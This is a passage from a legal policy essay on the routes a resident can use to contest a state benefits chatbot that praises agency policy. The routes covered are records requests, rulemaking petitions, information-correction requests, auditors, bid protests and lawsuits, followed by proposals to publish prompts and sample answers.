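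Exemption 4 protects confidential business information, and the vendor would raise it for its own prompts, filters and test results. In the leading case, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a South Dakota newspaper asked how much each store received through the food assistance program. The Court let the government withhold the figures because stores kept them private and had received an assurance of privacy. A vendor could make the same argument about its base prompt, but not about lines that the agency wrote. If the agency never obtained the vendor's prompt, it probably has no record to release.

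Agencies may also fear that users will exploit a published prompt. Outside law enforcement, FOIA has no obvious exemption that would let an agency withhold the prompt for that reason, because *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011) limited the exemption for internal rules to personnel matters.

The benefits department is a state agency, so state public records law applies, and the results of requests vary a lot between states. A reporter in Washington State got thousands of pages of local officials' ChatGPT conversations. Pennsylvania's open records office largely upheld the governor's refusal to release similar logs from more than two dozen agencies, according to WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited* (2026).

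In *25-ORD-365* (2025), the Kentucky Attorney General upheld Louisville's refusal to release the ChatGPT histories of the mayor's staff. The Attorney General reasoned that ChatGPT's output was always a preliminary draft because city policy required a human to review all of it. This lets an agency decide through its own policy what the public can see, the problem named in the title of *“Preliminary” by Policy?* (2026). But the same reasoning helps someone who wants records from a public chatbot, because its answers reach residents without review. In a footnote, the Attorney General added that an AI output could still record an agency's final action.

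Delay may be a bigger obstacle than any exemption. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that a simple request to the federal Department of Education took 171 days on average in fiscal 2025. NBC New York reporters who asked for the MyCity chatbot's contracts were still waiting more than two years later, after the city had taken the chatbot offline. The technology office had instead sent them a 697-page general agreement with Microsoft, according to Hoodline's *Mamdani's Open-Gov Talk Hits a Wall as City Sits on AI Secrets* (2026).

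A lawsuit can speed up the reply to a records request without getting any records released. On August 7, 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text of a White House framework for reviewing AI models before release, and it sued within weeks. On October 30, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Some of the exemptions it claimed involved national security, which would rarely apply to records about a benefits chatbot.

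The resident can improve her chances by asking for one thing that certainly exists, such as "the system prompt in force on October 1". Public Citizen's *FOIA Request Seeks OMB Records on Grok AI's Use* (2026) similarly asked for *final* compliance determinations and *completed* reviews, which are harder to withhold as deliberative. She can't make the agency run a new test, since records laws generally cover only existing records. The New York City Comptroller's *Sunlight in the City* makes this point about New York's law. A successful request won't change the chatbot, but having the prompt will help her with every other route.

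### Petitions and correction requests

Under 5 U.S.C. § 553(e), an interested person may ask a federal agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule. If a chatbot's prompt contains an unpublished interpretation of a statute, the petitioner can ask the agency to publish or change it. She could also propose a rule requiring the chatbot to take no side on policy. The agency must respond within a reasonable time and briefly explain any refusal.

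Section 553 exempts matters relating to benefits and contracts. Read literally, this removes the right to petition about them, though an agency may still accept a petition. "A reasonable time" can also be very long. Environmental groups filed the petition behind *Massachusetts v. EPA* in 1999, seeking limits on greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, and the Supreme Court ruled for the challengers in 2007. Courts review such refusals deferentially, and the petitioner needs standing to get that review.

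The Information Quality Act of 2000 lets "affected persons" ask a federal agency to correct information it disseminated. The requester has to identify a specific statement and show that it is inaccurate, unclear or biased in its presentation. Under White House guidance from 2019, agencies are to answer within 120 days unless the requester agrees to wait longer.

The resident should direct this request at the web page behind the answer. The White House budget office's guidelines exclude correspondence with individuals, and an agency could argue that a private chat counts as such correspondence. A request about a page in the document store is much stronger, and correcting the page may correct every answer that draws on it. The request would work for "the requirement raised employment by 20%" if the studies found no such thing, but not for "the requirement is fair", which is an opinion. If the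 agency refuses, she can appeal within the agency but probably can't go to court. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a federal appeals court held that the act gives nobody a legal right to correct information.

### Auditors, legislators and rival vendors

An inspector general is a watchdog inside a federal agency, and anyone can send one a complaint. The most useful complaint alleges waste or a broken rule, for example that the agency paid for bias tests it never received. The inspector general decides whether to investigate and can only recommend changes. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, which may make their successors more cautious about investigating a politically sensitive chatbot.

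GAO takes most of its work from Congress, so a resident who suspects covert propaganda should persuade a legislator to request an opinion. That can take more than a year. The Environmental Protection Agency's Thunderclap message went out in September 2014, and GAO ruled on it in December 2015. A legislator can act faster by questioning officials at a hearing, and the legislature can bar the agency from spending money on a chatbot that argues for the agency's policies.

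Local auditors can look at a chatbot more closely. The New York City Comptroller concluded that MyCity, the city's online portal, had poor project management and contract oversight. But the office in charge did not have to follow the Comptroller's recommendations.

A bid protest has more force, but only a company that bid or wanted to bid can file one, and it needs a direct economic interest in the contract. A rival vendor could argue that the terms of a purchase are unlawful, or that the agency chose a model that failed the tests the agency had advertised. The rival must also show that the mistake hurt its own chances. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has to decide within 100 days, and a protest filed there in time usually pauses the contract. GAO can only recommend a remedy, while the Court of Federal Claims, which also hears protests, can order one.

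This route is unlikely to help after the purchase. If the winning model starts generating praise for the work requirement six months later, GAO will treat that as a matter between the agency and its vendor. The resident can't protest at any stage, but a rival vendor might use her test results if she publishes them before the agency chooses a model.

### A lawsuit over the chatbot itself

A lawsuit is the most expensive route. The plaintiff must have standing and show a violation of law, and a suit under the Administrative Procedure Act usually also requires a final agency action. The case can take years. In 2017, Harold Shurtleff asked Boston to fly his flag, and he won in the Supreme Court in 2022. A court could order the benefits department to switch off a filter or treat letter writers equally, but it would be reluctant to write the chatbot's prompt.

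Courts can closely examine an agency's use of AI once someone has suffered a concrete loss. In May 2026, a federal judge blocked the termination of roughly $100 million in humanities grants, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026). She criticized officials for using ChatGPT to help choose which grants to cancel, but that case was about lost funding, whereas the resident is complaining about three paragraphs of praise.

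| Route | Government speech | Agency action | The vendor's speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Ask officials to change the message | Ask a person to review the result | Ask the vendor to change the model or filter |
| Records request | Good for the agency's prompt and policy papers | Strongest, since agencies must publish many interpretations anyway | Limited to what the agency holds and the vendor can't keep confidential |
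| Petition for a rule | The agency can easily refuse | Useful against an unpublished reading of the law | Can only ask the agency to change what it buys |
| Correction request | Facts, not opinions | Poor for individual decisions, which have their own appeals | Only if the agency sponsored or adopted the statement |
| Auditors and legislators | Propaganda, campaigning and funding | Unfair or careless administration | Contract oversight |
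| Bid protest | Rival vendors only | Rival vendors only | Rival vendors only |
| Lawsuit | Needs a limit outside the Free Speech Clause | Needs a final action that harms the plaintiff | No free-speech claim unless the vendor's conduct counts as the state's |

### Whether voters can correct a private answer

If the praise is government speech, the traditional reply is that the resident can vote. In *Board of Regents v. Southworth* (2000), Justice Kennedy wrote that a government promoting its policies is "accountable to the electorate and the political process for its advocacy". Schiller traces the same argument through *Summum*.

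But voters may know that the department is speaking without seeing what it says. Anyone on a Texas road could see the license plates in *Walker*, while the chatbot's praise appeared only on one resident's screen. Her neighbor may have asked the same question and received a neutral answer.

People who compare their results might still miss a disadvantage to one side. In the worked test of letters to legislators, one supporter and one opponent who did so would have had a 90% chance of seeing no disadvantage to the opponent.

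Defenders of the doctrine could answer that a public chatbot is easier to check than a caseworker's phone calls. Anyone can ask it questions, and reporters exposed America.gov's contradictions on its first day. New York offers the best support for this view. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot We Caught Telling Businesses* (2026), a member of the new mayor's transition team had seen the reporting on MyCity's errors. The chatbot closed soon after the mayor took office.

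But that took almost two years after the first published tests, and the mayor presented the closure as a way to save money during a $12 billion budget gap. Reporters could also check MyCity's answers against city law. A slight lean in answers about policy makes a weaker news story, and outsiders can't easily test a chatbot that sits behind a login or adapts to each user. Even voters who learn of the lean have to weigh it against everything else a governor does.

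Some scholars Schiller cites raise the more basic objection that government speech can change how people vote and so weaken voting as a check on that speech. The experiment with slanted chatbots gives this some support, since people who noticed the bias were no less affected by it. The political defense therefore seems weak for private answers unless outsiders test the chatbot regularly and publish what they find.

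### Proposals to make the answers visible

Helen Norton, a law professor, would let an agency claim the government-speech defense only if the public can tell that the government is speaking. For a chatbot, identifying the speaker is the smaller problem, because the department's name is already on the page. The condition would help more if it also required the agency to publish the chatbot's instructions. Even then, the threat of losing the defense matters only when someone has standing to sue, and most listeners don't.

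A separate duty to publish would avoid that difficulty. Zansberg argues that when government uses AI, the public is entitled to know the prompts, data and programming that shape the output. The case is strongest for the agency's own prompt, because officials wrote it. Vendors would object to disclosing theirs, and agencies would again worry that users might exploit the instructions. A more serious objection is that a neutral prompt could mislead the public if the slant comes from the documents the chatbot searches, so the duty should also cover a list of those documents.

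Hickok's organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, proposes public registries of the AI systems that agencies buy, independent checks of vendors' claims and a public channel for reporting problems. Critics say such requirements make purchasing slower and more expensive. Agencies may also ignore them. A White House memo required agencies to disclose their uses of AI every year, but Hickok says the November 2025 deadline passed with nothing published.

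The free-speech group FIRE wants to expose informal pressure. Its *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* proposes a law that would make federal officials disclose their communications with online services, including chatbots, about moderating content. If the law covered an agency's communications with its own vendor, the public could find out whether an official had asked the vendor to make the chatbot refuse to discuss the 2020 election. The disclosures would also include many routine technical requests, so the law would need to separate those from requests to change what the chatbot says about a subject.

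Publishing a sample of real conversations would show the answers themselves. British government staff already analyze questions and answers internally to check their quality, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record from the government's technology department, DSIT. Releasing conversations is harder when people are asking about food assistance. A message about losing a job at the local plant and a husband who has just left could identify someone in a small town even without her name. North Carolina, for example, makes social services records confidential, as UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* notes.

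A random sample would also contain few answers about contested policy. If 1% of conversations concern it, a sample of 200 would include about two. The department could instead write its own test questions and publish the chatbot's answers every month, which would reveal nothing about residents' private lives. Officials might then tune the chatbot to those questions, so they should replace some of the questions each month.

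The closest example so far of public comment on a value specification is the debate over GSA's contract clause. EPIC (2026) and its coalition partners commented on both drafts, and GSA revised the clause after each round. A benefits department could likewise invite comments on its few pages of rules for contested questions. The companies and advocacy groups that commented on GSA's clause have staff to write comments, but a family applying for food assistance probably won't send any, so the department would have to ask some of the chatbot's users directly. It also couldn't wait 60 days to fix a wrong income limit, which is a good reason to take comments on the policy and leave factual corrections to staff.
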